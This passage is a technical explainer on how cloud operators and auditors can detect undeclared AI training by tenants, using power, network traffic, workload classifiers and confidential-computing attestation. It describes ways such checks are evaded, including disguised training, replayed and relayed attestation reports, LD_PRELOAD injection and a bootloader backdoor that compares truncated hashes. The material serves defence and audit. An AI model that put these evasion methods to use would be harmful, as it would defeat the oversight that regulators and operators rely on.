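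The operator might be able to use electricity meters to rule out that a tenant reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, because a server draws considerably more power when its GPUs are working than when they are idle. If the meters show that the GPUs were idle for more than 16% of the month, or about five days in total, the tenant can't have reached that number even at full speed for the rest of the time. A chat service with little traffic at night could easily leave its GPUs idle for that long.

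Power is a poorer guide to how many operations a busy GPU performs, because Heim and colleagues note that consumption doesn't rise in proportion to performance. An operator can run known jobs on an identical server and compare their power use with the tenant's, but two jobs that use the same power may still perform different numbers of operations. The GPU's own counters would give a more direct figure, but confidential mode disables them.

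The bound also depends on the number format. B200s calculate about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which would raise the bound to 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which would lower it to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The operator can't see which format the tenant uses, so a strict bound has to be based on the fastest format the tenant could train in. If that is 4-bit, the GPUs would have to be idle for at least 58% of the month to rule out a reportable run.

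For a small part of the cluster, the bound can be enough by itself. An operator that suspects only 28 of the servers can rule out a complete training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on them in 30 days, because their 224 GPUs could perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time with 8-bit numbers and 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> with 4-bit numbers.

However, it could have been part of one. At 40% of peak speed, all 1,024 GPUs would need about 63 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, and the tenant could continue the run by renewing the contract, opening a second account or taking the partly trained model to another company. Heim and colleagues want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate shows that a customer could soon cross a threshold. If the tenant moves between companies, each operator sees only its own share, and someone would have to combine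 their records to detect the whole run.

Anyone who sets such thresholds should first recalculate published estimates. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This implies a peak speed of 6.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip, but an H100 reaches nearly 10<sup>15</sup> with 16-bit numbers. At that speed and the same utilisation, about 38,000 H100s would be enough. An operator that examined only customers with at least 60,000 would therefore miss one with 45,000.

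### What traffic between servers suggests

The operator's switches count the data that passes between servers, even if the tenant encrypts it. Suppose the tenant secretly trains a model with 70 billion weights on all 128 servers. In a common method, each server processes different examples and calculates its own corrections to the weights. The servers must then average their corrections after every step. Each server's corrections take up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and with a standard way of averaging, each server sends about 280 gigabytes per step.

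A chat server producing 50,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send 200 kilobytes of text per second, or perhaps a few megabytes with the usual packaging, and it would send this to users rather than to other servers. The training traffic would also come in regular bursts on all servers at once. Confidential mode makes these bursts longer. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between processor and GPU, each GPU would need at least 3.5 seconds per step to send its share.

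An Nvidia B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight has about 1.5 terabytes. This is enough to hold a model with a trillion weights in an 8-bit format, so the tenant could serve most open-weight chat models with hardly any traffic between servers. Heavy traffic between servers would therefore count against the tenant's declaration that it is serving one of these models.

The traffic may also have an innocent explanation. The tenant may copy the model to every server at the start. Very large models sometimes run across several servers, and some services process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, passing intermediate results between them. The operator should check whether the traffic continues after start-up and repeats at regular intervals, and ask the tenant how the service is set up.

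Light traffic is weaker evidence in the tenant's favour, because each server could be training its own small model, or the tenant could be using a training method that needs little communication.

Network traffic can help the operator distinguish a public chat service from a large training run. A chat service should have many connections from users, with the number rising and falling over the day. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to have little contact with the internet. If 100 of the servers received user connections all day and the other 28 received none but drew full power, the operator would have good reason to ask about the 28.

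### Telling training from inference

Inference and training both pass data forward through a model, but training then works backward through it to calculate and apply a change to each weight. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference.

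The difference between training and inference is visible in a cloud company's power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in cloud data centres, where training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because many GPUs peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

Early experiments on workload classification tried to identify what kind of program was running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) used records of processor and GPU utilisation, memory use and temperature from 3,430 jobs on a research cluster. Researchers had run the jobs themselves and labelled each with one of ten types of neural network. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers told the ten types apart with 95% accuracy, and that accuracy was similar for scientific computing jobs, in some studies from power draw alone.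 These results suggest that different programs leave recognisable traces, but a classifier that can identify a network's design can't necessarily distinguish training from use.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether standard GPU readings can reveal training. They recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once per second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, including the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and mislabeled 3.06% of non-training samples as training. It was over 99% accurate on GPU models that were not used to develop it, as long as nobody tried to disguise the job.

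This method works poorly for an operator once the tenant turns on confidential mode, because the readings come from NVIDIA's management software, which then runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. The operator would have to ask the tenant for the readings, and a tenant that controls the software can make them up. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the readings, but they acknowledge that this would require additional hardware protection when the monitored party controls all the software.

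An electrical probe can monitor a GPU without relying on the tenant's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and recorded its current in 930 five-second samples. The GPU ran 17 open-weight language models, in training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because the GPU then mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws current in a different pattern.

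Gargiulo and Kulp consider an outside auditor who distrusts the company that runs the servers. A cloud operator has an easier task because it owns the cables and can reach them without the tenant's permission. But it would need 1,024 probes for the running example, and it would have to retest the classifier in confidential mode because encryption changes the timing of a GPU's work. Slower meters for a whole facility would be cheaper, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham have so far tested that approach only on simulated data, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

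A tenant's declaration can make classification easier. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU doing only the declared work (inference and idling), then looked for anything that differed from it. The detector needed no examples of training. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one H200 and a small model with 168 million weights, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial chat service with many kinds of users.

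This method depends on a clean reference recording. If the recording omits some of the declared work, the detector raises constant alarms, which make the mistake obvious. But if it contains hidden training, the detector may later accept such training, and Kimpson found that adding 18 contaminated samples to 340 clean ones could be enough to cause this. An operator that can't see inside the tenant's virtual machines can't be sure that the tenant runs only the chat service during the recording. In the running example, the operator could download the same open-weight model and make the recording on its own server, although the tenant's software and settings may differ.

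### Why an accurate classifier can still be mostly wrong

Laboratory results may not carry over to a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The traces a workload leaves also change as models and training methods change. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so it may spend much of its training time producing text, which looks like inference.

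Even if the accuracy did carry over, the classifier would raise many false alarms, because most jobs are legitimate. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It will catch 19 of the 20, but it will also flag 499 of the 9,980 legitimate jobs. Only 19 of the 518 alarms, fewer than 4%, will be correct. With the false alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the share of correct alarms rises to about 6%.

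Continuous monitoring of many GPUs would produce many false alarms. Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence for a rate, but if that rate held for each of the 1,024 GPUs in the running example, the operator would receive about 116 false alarms per hour, or 84,000 in 30 days. The operator would have to combine signals from many GPUs and ignore isolated alarms.

Repeating the measurement doesn't always help. If the classifier mislabels an unusual chat service as training, it will probably do so again the next day.

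An operator can reduce the share of false alarms by checking only large customers, as Heim and colleagues recommend. Suppose 100 customers rent enough GPUs for a run that a regulator would care about, and five of them are training without saying so. With the same 5% error, the classifier would produce about five correct alarms and five false ones. The operator can ask each of these ten customers for an explanation. It shouldn't report all ten to a regulator as violations, and certainly shouldn't switch off their servers automatically.

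The right sensitivity for a classifier depends on who receives its alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to miss less, while a cloud company would rather not accuse paying customers. If both use the same classifier, they should agree on the threshold before it flags anyone.

### Disguised training

A tenant can try to hide training by making the job look more like another workload. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. The classifier recognised every disguise it had been trained on, but it detected only 43 to 87% of the training under the hardest new disguises, which were designed by someone who knew how it worked. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new.

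With their electrical probe, Gargiulo and Kulp detected three of four disguises at least 99% of the time without having studied them in advance. They detected the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks specifically for weight updates raised that to at least 98%. The results are encouraging for operators, but the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a tenant with a lot of money at stake might find better ones.

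Disguise also reduced training speed by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. With the same loss, the tenant in the running example would complete between 1.5 and 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of useful training a month, instead of 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 40% of peak speed. It would then need roughly three to seven months, instead of 63 days, to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and would pay for all 1,024 GPUs throughout.

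## Checking an attestation report

Power and traffic readings can suggest that a server is training a model, but they can't identify the program. An attestation report gives better evidence, because the hardware signs a hash of the software it loaded. Without careful checks, though, the recipient may accept an old report, one from a processor with known security flaws, or one about a different machine.

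### One check, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to check one of the 128 servers in the running example, and the tenant has agreed to answer its requests.

1. The auditor sends the confidential VM a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software inside the VM asks the processor for a report and passes on the nonce. The report has a free field of 64 bytes for such data, and the software often adds a hash of its own public key.
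3. The processor fills in the measurement, the firmware versions and the VM's settings, and signs the report.
4. The software asks each of the server's eight GPUs for a separate signed report.
5. The auditor checks all nine reports.
6. If the model's weights are encrypted, a key broker releases their key only after the reports have passed. The open-weight model in the running example doesn't need this step.

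*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, describes how AMD and Intel carry out step 3. On AMD chips, a small separate processor writes and signs the report. On Intel chips, the TDX module writes it, and a second Intel program confirms that the report comes from the same machine before signing it. Intel calls the signed report a *quote*.

The auditor starts by checking the report's signature. For an AMD chip, AMD certifies the chip's signing key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. The auditor should get the public half of the root key from AMD, not from the operator or the tenant. The auditor also needs the current list of revoked certificates, because a signature from a revoked key is still mathematically valid. If someone has stolen a signing key and the manufacturer hasn't noticed, these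 checks won't detect reports forged with it.

The auditor then compares the other fields with the values it expects. The table shows the result for two servers, with invented values.

| Field | Expected | Server 12 | Server 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, certificate not revoked | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | The number just sent | Matches | Matches |
| Public key hash | The key used for this connection | Matches | Matches |
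| Firmware version | 12 or later | 12 | 12 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off |
| Measurement | a41f…7c | a41f…7c | 08be…d2 |
| GPU reports | Eight, confidential mode on, developer mode off | As expected | As expected |
| **Result** | | **Pass** | **Fail** |

The debug setting matters because debug mode lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory. A report from a VM in this mode can be genuine even though the operator can see everything the VM does.

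Server 101's report is also genuine, so its processor loaded different software. That software might be a training program, or the chat service after an update that changed one line. The auditor should ask the tenant for the software that produces 08be…d2, and treat the server as unexplained until it has a copy. If the signature had been invalid, the auditor would have learned even less, because it would have had no reason to believe any of the fields.

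Real reports can contain several measurements. Intel's has one that the hardware fixes when it creates the VM, and four that software can add entries to later. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs several separate programs in one confidential VM. Its verifier checks Intel's signature, the operating system, the log of start-up events and the identity of the particular program. Without the last check, it would accept any program running on the approved operating system.

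### Evidence from the GPUs

A GPU has to supply its own evidence because the processor's report doesn't cover it. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacturing, and neither software nor the host system can read it. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a verifier compares the report with known good values. NVIDIA also offers a service that checks both the GPU's report and the processor's measurements.

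The auditor still needs to know that the GPUs are attached to the VM it is checking. If it sends the same nonce to all nine chips, it learns only that their reports are recent. The eight GPU reports could come from another server.

By itself, a valid GPU report shows only that the GPU exists and is in confidential mode. The approved software inside the VM can link the GPU reports to the processor's report. It has already agreed session keys with the GPUs attached to the VM, so it can collect their reports directly and put a hash of them in the free field of the processor's report, so that the processor's signature covers them too. This works only if the measurement in the processor's report matches the approved software, because altered software could include GPU reports from somewhere else.

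For the whole order, the auditor should receive 128 processor reports and 1,024 GPU reports. Each GPU has its own key, so the auditor can also tell if the same GPU appears twice.

### Who can ask for a report

The usual names for the roles come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The *attester* produces the evidence, the *verifier* checks it, and the *relying party* decides what to do with the result. An auditor can be both verifier and relying party, or leave the checking to a service it trusts. Someone also has to supply the expected measurement.

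Anyone who can reach the software in the VM can send it a nonce, but the software doesn't have to return a report. If it doesn't, the operator can't get one from outside the VM, because the hypervisor can't ordinarily request a report for a running VM.

Attestation is normally meant to convince the tenant or the model owner. A tenant that built its own image can compute the expected measurement, and a match with the report shows that the operator started the image unaltered. A model owner can do the same for the serving software it has approved. A user of the chat service can also check the report if the tenant publishes the software and its expected measurement.

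Operators and auditors depend on the tenant for both the reports and the expected measurement, so the contract should give them the right to request reports, a copy of the expected measurement, and access to the software that produces it.

The operator's one advantage over other verifiers is that it knows which processors are in its servers. An AMD report can include the chip's identifier, so the operator can check whether the report comes from one of the 128 servers the tenant rented. An auditor could make the same check with a list of identifiers from the operator.

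An attestation report doesn't identify the server on every cloud. AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with a key that identifies the company rather than the chip, which makes it easier to move VMs between machines. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses this kind of key. An auditor can learn from such a signature that a VM runs on Amazon's hardware, but not which server it runs on.

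### When the operator also runs the verification service

Some operators offer to check attestation reports for their customers. A tenant that uses this service is relying on the operator, even though confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust it. This problem doesn't arise when an operator checks a report for its own purposes, to learn about a tenant.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all keep control over critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, and that in some cases the providers intervene in attestation itself.

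Microsoft's AMD-based confidential VMs could not access the hardware directly. A Microsoft software layer inside the VM requested the report once, while the VM was loading, and stored it. Customers who asked later got the stored copy, so they couldn't put their own nonce in the report. Microsoft's verification service could add a nonce to its own signed statement, but this showed only that the statement was new. Customers who checked the report themselves still had to use the stored copy.

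The service ran in a trusted execution environment and provided an attestation report on itself. But its code was closed, so customers could compare its measurement only with a value from Microsoft. The layer inside the VM was also closed, so they couldn't reproduce its measurement either.

On AWS, customers could request a report directly from the hardware, include their own nonce and check the result with open-source tools. The measured firmware was also open source. However, an AWS tool modified the customer's disk image before launch, and the measurement didn't cover the operating system, so customers who did all the checking themselves still had to trust Amazon.

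These findings are from 2025 and may be out of date. For example, Microsoft was developing an open-source version of its layer but wasn't yet using it in these VMs. Auditors who receive a "verified" result should ask whether their nonce reached the hardware, who compared the measurement with the expected value, and where that value came from.

The answers may also matter legally. Eisoldt and colleagues cite gematik, a German certification body, which requires confidential computing for electronic patient records. In these systems, the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to access the cryptographic keys. A hospital that relies on the provider's own assurance would struggle to show that the provider lacks this access.

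### Old reports and outdated firmware

In a *replay attack*, someone presents an old but genuine report. The tenant in the running example could run the declared chat service on server 101 for an hour, save the report, and then restart the server with a training program. Anyone who later accepted the saved report would believe the chat service was still running. A fresh nonce exposes this because the saved report contains the wrong number.

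Published software has got the nonce check wrong. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a flaw in how an open-source project for verifying attestation evidence checks freshness. In August 2026, the confidential computing project Cocos AI published a security advisory about its own verifier, which could accept AMD reports with an empty free field. An auditor can test its verifier by giving it an old report and one without a nonce. The verifier should reject both.

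A correct nonce shows that the report is new, but the launch measurement inside it describes the software at start-up. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, before the workload starts. To find out whether the tenant has since restarted a server with different software, an auditor has to request new reports, preferably at times the tenant can't predict.

Outdated firmware is easier to spot because its version number is below the verifier's minimum, even when the report's signature and measurement are correct. On AMD processors, the signing key depends partly on the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware can't sign a report as if it were up to date. But if the verifier doesn't set a minimum, it will accept a processor with known flaws that let the operator into the VM.

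The operator installs the processor firmware, so a late update can cause its own tenants to fail this check. Suppose the manufacturer releases a security update on Monday and the operator needs two weeks to install it on all 128 servers. A verifier that requires the new version on Tuesday will reject every server. If it waits the full two weeks, it will accept machines with a publicly known flaw. The parties should agree in advance how long an update may take, and allow less time for serious flaws.

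### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose server 12 runs the declared chat service and server 101 secretly trains a model. The auditor connects to server 101 and sends it a nonce. Server 101 forwards the nonce to server 12, receives a genuine, fresh report, and passes it on to the auditor. The report's signature, nonce and measurement are all correct, but the report describes server 12. An attacker could also use this *relay attack* to get a model's key from a key broker.

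To prevent this, the verifier has to tie the report to the connection it arrives through. Most systems try to do this within TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. A TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the server presents a public key and signs a message to prove it holds the matching private key. Both sides also agree on new secret keys to encrypt their traffic. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to this process.

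One way to stop a server from presenting another server's report is to put a hash of each server's public key in its report's free field. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes how the verifier recomputes this hash from the key it receives in the handshake. If server 101 presents server 12's report with its own key, the hashes won't match. If it presents server 12's public key, it can't sign the handshake without the matching private key. Server 101 could still forward the encrypted traffic to server 12, but only server 12 could read it.

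This defence fails if someone else has server 12's private key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake. Four of them include a single value in the report: a random number from TLS, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. Using ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol, they found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

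How hard the attack is depends on what the report includes, as Sardar (2026), of TU Dresden, illustrates in slides for a July IETF meeting. If the report includes only a random number from the handshake, the attacker just has to forward messages. If it includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the private key, which might leak through a software flaw or have been supplied from outside the VM.

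An auditor should worry most about private keys that come from outside the VM. Website owners often install the same private key on many servers so users can connect to any of them. If the tenant did this in the running example, server 101 would already have server 12's key and wouldn't need to steal it. The auditor should therefore require the approved software to generate its private key inside the VM and never export it.

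Researchers disagree about how likely a server's key is to leak without a physical attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that only a physical attack could extract the key, so it treats a report that includes the server's certificate as robust. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can leak without physical access, for example if a poor random number generator makes them predictable. They point to some AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but they don't claim that this has compromised any particular attested TLS system.

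People use attestation to find out which software is at the other end of a connection. If the private key used for attested TLS is stolen, they may accept a machine that has never passed a check. A stolen key also allows impersonation on ordinary TLS, so attested TLS is no worse in that respect.

The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel processors. Sardar and colleagues compare that score with scores of up to 5.9 for several hardware attacks, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is a little unfair because two of the physical attacks on their list have no score. The evidence for the flaw is strong. ESORICS 2026, a security conference, accepted the underlying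 paper after peer review, and several vendors have confirmed the problem. The researchers have not published exploit code.

### How vendors and standards bodies have responded

When Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026, there was no patch. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recommended up-to-date firmware and strict checks of every field in the report, but warned that these measures would only reduce the risk. Oina and Miladinovic later announced, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, a new Cocos AI design that ties the report to the keys protecting the handshake. Sardar and colleagues want a stronger connection, to the keys that encrypt the data sent afterwards. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both critical, including one for the verifier that accepted an empty field.

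Other vendors have also had to respond:

- Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on its product Contrast in July. Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast still vulnerable in September.
- Privasys published several advisories in early September and moved two of its programs to attestation after the handshake.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration software is no longer in active use. Its maintainers archived it in July, five days after it was declared vulnerable.
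- Meta's AI service remains vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues, whose timeline lists no acknowledgement from Meta. Sardar (2026) notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the service extensively, though without formal methods.

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in one method of tying attestation reports to network connections, not in the hardware. This is a fair reading of the research, though Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design.

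Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake. By then, both ends share secret keys unique to their connection and can derive the same value from them. The server includes this value in its report, and the auditor compares it with its own. If server 101 sits between the auditor and server 12, it has a separate connection to each, with different secrets. Server 12's report will contain the value from its connection with server 101, which won't match the auditor's, even if server 101 has server 12's private key. The approved software must compute the value itself, because otherwise server 101 could supply the value the auditor expects.

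The IETF's SEAT working group on attested connections is still discussing competing proposals. One draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026 because of relay attacks. Its successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues say that the first round is still vulnerable and that the second round makes the first unnecessary. Their document is also a draft, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it.

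Another proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), ties the report to a value that the server generates anew for each connection, without requiring changes to the TLS software. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs derive a key that is the same only if both run on the same machine. One program encrypts the nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, but decryption fails if the request went to another machine. *TEE Anchor* adds proof of which organisation owns the machine, which a cloud operator could readily supply.

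Without waiting for a standard, an auditor in the running example can challenge all 128 servers at the same time and require reports from 128 different processors on the operator's list. If server 101 relays its challenge to server 12, server 12's processor will appear twice. The check works only if the reports identify individual chips, and it doesn't rule out a second VM on the same machine. The operator can also look for unexpected traffic between servers during the check.

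### Releasing a key only after the check

Attestation is more effective when something depends on the result. In *attested key release*, a model owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, along with a policy specifying which software may receive the key.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that has spent millions training a model and wants to license it to a customer. The customer stores the encrypted weights on its own systems. When it starts the serving software in a confidential VM, the software sends the broker an attestation report, receives the key and decrypts the weights in memory. If the customer runs different software, or the same software with different start-up settings, it gets no key and cannot decrypt the weights.

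Whoever controls the broker can release the key to anyone, so the model owner shouldn't let the cloud operator run the broker on an ordinary server. Confidential AI puts the broker in its own confidential VM. Yang and colleagues do something similar with their key service, and require the service and the machine requesting a key to check each other's reports.

The *Weight Custody Manifest* is an attempt to standardise this arrangement. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released it in September 2026 as a developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the process:

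1. The protected workload asks a key broker for a nonce that it can use only once.
2. The workload returns evidence from the processor and, if the policy requires it, from the GPU. The evidence covers the nonce, a measurement of the running workload and a public key for this particular launch.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only the holder of the launch's private key can read it.

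The last step also makes a relay attack harder, because an attacker who intercepts the broker's response can't decrypt it without the approved workload's private key.

Model owners can withdraw access later. This should stop a workload from getting the key the next time it starts, but a VM that has already decrypted the weights can keep using them until it restarts, unless the approved software enforces an expiry date.

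Key release is of limited use to an operator that wants to know what a tenant runs. It controls which software can open a protected model, but it doesn't stop a VM from loading a different model that needs no key, such as the open-weight model in the running example. If a tenant uses a protected model, the broker's log shows how many VMs received the key and when.

OPAQUE says it ran the whole exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite also use artificial certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol's rules, but a model owner still has to test the actual servers with real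 processor and GPU reports before trusting them with its weights.

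## Tying the report to particular code and weights

Server 12 in the running example returned a valid report with the expected measurement, a41f…7c, so it started from the image that the tenant declared. To conclude that it runs the declared chat service with the declared model, the auditor also needs to know:

- whether the measurement covers everything that affects the software's behaviour
- whether the image really comes from the source code the auditor has read
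- whether every user gets the same version
- which weights the software has loaded

Much of the public evidence on how these checks work in practice comes from WhatsApp. Its Private Processing service uses language models to summarise messages and suggest wording. The models run in confidential VMs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read the messages. Meta is the operator, tenant and model owner, and the users' phones check the attestation reports.

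Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways Meta's own staff could defeat the system. Six consultants with full access to the source code spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

### What the measurement covers

The processor hashes only a few files at launch, but these files can contain the hashes of others. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company has since updated, describes such a chain:

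1. The processor hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and a small start-up file system.
2. The start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. The VM compares the GPU's attestation report with known good values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they don't match.
4. Software in the main file system checks each container, model and prompt before loading it.

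If someone changes one byte of the main file system, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the start-up file system. Changing the stored hash to match would alter the start-up file system and therefore the launch measurement. This way, one short value can cover many gigabytes of software, as long as the chain of hashes covers every file.

Containers, models and prompts that the VM loads after launch don't change the launch measurement. Meta's software collects evidence about them and puts a hash of it in the attestation report's free field. Each VM loads its application container only once, and Meta has to restart the VM to change the container's version.

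Trail of Bits found two gaps in an earlier version of this chain. The first involved *environment variables*, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. The VM received a file of these settings from the host machine after the processor had taken the measurement. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra code library. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how a malicious employee could have used it to load code that logged every message to a secret server, while the attestation report remained valid.

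The second gap concerned ACPI tables, which the hypervisor uses to describe a virtual machine (VM)'s hardware to its operating system. The tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during start-up. Hess and colleagues added a table for a fake device, and the program in that table wrote a value they chose to an address they chose in the VM's memory. The launch measurement stayed the same. An attacker could have used this to steal messages or encryption keys.

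Meta closed both gaps. A new bootloader checks the ACPI tables, and any tampering with them now changes the measurement. Meta also limited which characters environment variables can contain and blocked dangerous names such as `LD_PRELOAD`. The variables apparently remain outside the measurement, so a reviewer has to read the code that filters them and judge whether it misses anything.

A measurement can also cover a check that doesn't work. WhatsApp's VMs checked models and prompts against a public log, but when Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, and the main service still started. The configuration made the check run first but didn't require it to pass. Meta has fixed this too. Trail of Bits recommends *negative testing*, in which testers supply a wrong file to see whether the system rejects it.

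By the launch, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The other eight were low-severity or informational. NCC Group (2025), another security firm, audited the same service separately and found 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Both audits concerned a VM whose owner wants the measurement to be complete. An auditor who distrusts a tenant can't assume the tenant wants this, because the tenant may leave a setting out on purpose. Suppose the serving software in the running example reads its model's location from an unmeasured environment variable. The tenant could then direct one server to the declared model and another to a stolen one, and both would report a41f…7c. The auditor should ask for a list of every file and setting the VM accepts after launch. The evidence in the report must cover each one, or measured code must limit what it can do.

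Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes more of the settings in the measurement. Gloria Z describes a design in which the kernel's start-up settings commit the VM to a particular configuration file, and a program that runs first enforces the file's requirements. But an attacker who takes over the kernel later could swap files without changing the launch measurement. Gloria Z therefore favours images that contain little beyond the kernel and the application, with no remote log-in or tools for installing software.

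### From source code to binary

A compiler turns the source code that people write and review into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The measurement identifies the binary. Whoever controls the build can add a back door to the binary without changing the source code.

With a *reproducible build*, anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that one party publish the binary and the others repeat the build and compare the results. Compiling the program, packaging it as a container and packaging the container for the TEE must all be reproducible. A different time stamp in a single file changes the hash, so the comparison can fail even if nobody has tampered with the build.

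If a build isn't reproducible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source code, which is more work and less conclusive. They can also rely on a trusted builder. Gloria Z's example is GitHub Actions, an automated service that can build software and sign a statement about where it came from. An auditor then has to trust the builder, but that is better than having to trust the tenant.

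Outsiders can't reproduce WhatsApp's VM images from public sources. Hess and colleagues describe how a single engineer could have exploited this. Meta staff compiled the bootloader by hand and kept it in internal storage. The engineer could have replaced it with a version that compared only the first four bytes of each hash, instead of all 32, when checking the files it loads next. The replacement would have behaved normally in tests. It would have changed the launch measurement, but during a regular update the engineer's colleagues would have expected a new measurement and approved it.

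The engineer would then need a malicious start-up file whose hash begins with the same four bytes as the genuine one. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can find a match by trying slightly different versions of the malicious file. Matching all 32 bytes would be infeasible. The malicious file would give the engineer full control of a VM that still had an approved measurement. Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, even Meta's security engineers, would ever discover such a change.

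Meta has since introduced automated builds that record the source of each binary, and says it is working towards reproducible builds. Trail of Bits considers the issue partly resolved. Meta's staff can now trace a binary to its source, but outside researchers still have to search the binaries for malicious code, and a single changed instruction could create a back door.

### Logging every release

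A company could publish a clean version of its software and secretly run a different one for a particular user. If a phone gets its list of approved measurements from the company, it will accept whatever the company adds to the list. A *transparency log* is a public record of releases that the company can add to but can't edit.

Before Meta releases a new version, it sends the hash to the internet company Cloudflare, which records it in such a log and signs it. WhatsApp connects to a VM only if Cloudflare has signed its measurement. A version made for one user would therefore have to appear in the log. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run for a while as long as somebody is likely to find it eventually.

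Meta also sends requests through an outside relay that hides the user's network address while the system chooses a server. This makes it harder to direct a particular user to a compromised machine. Users can turn on reports that include the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature, so a researcher can see which version handled a request.

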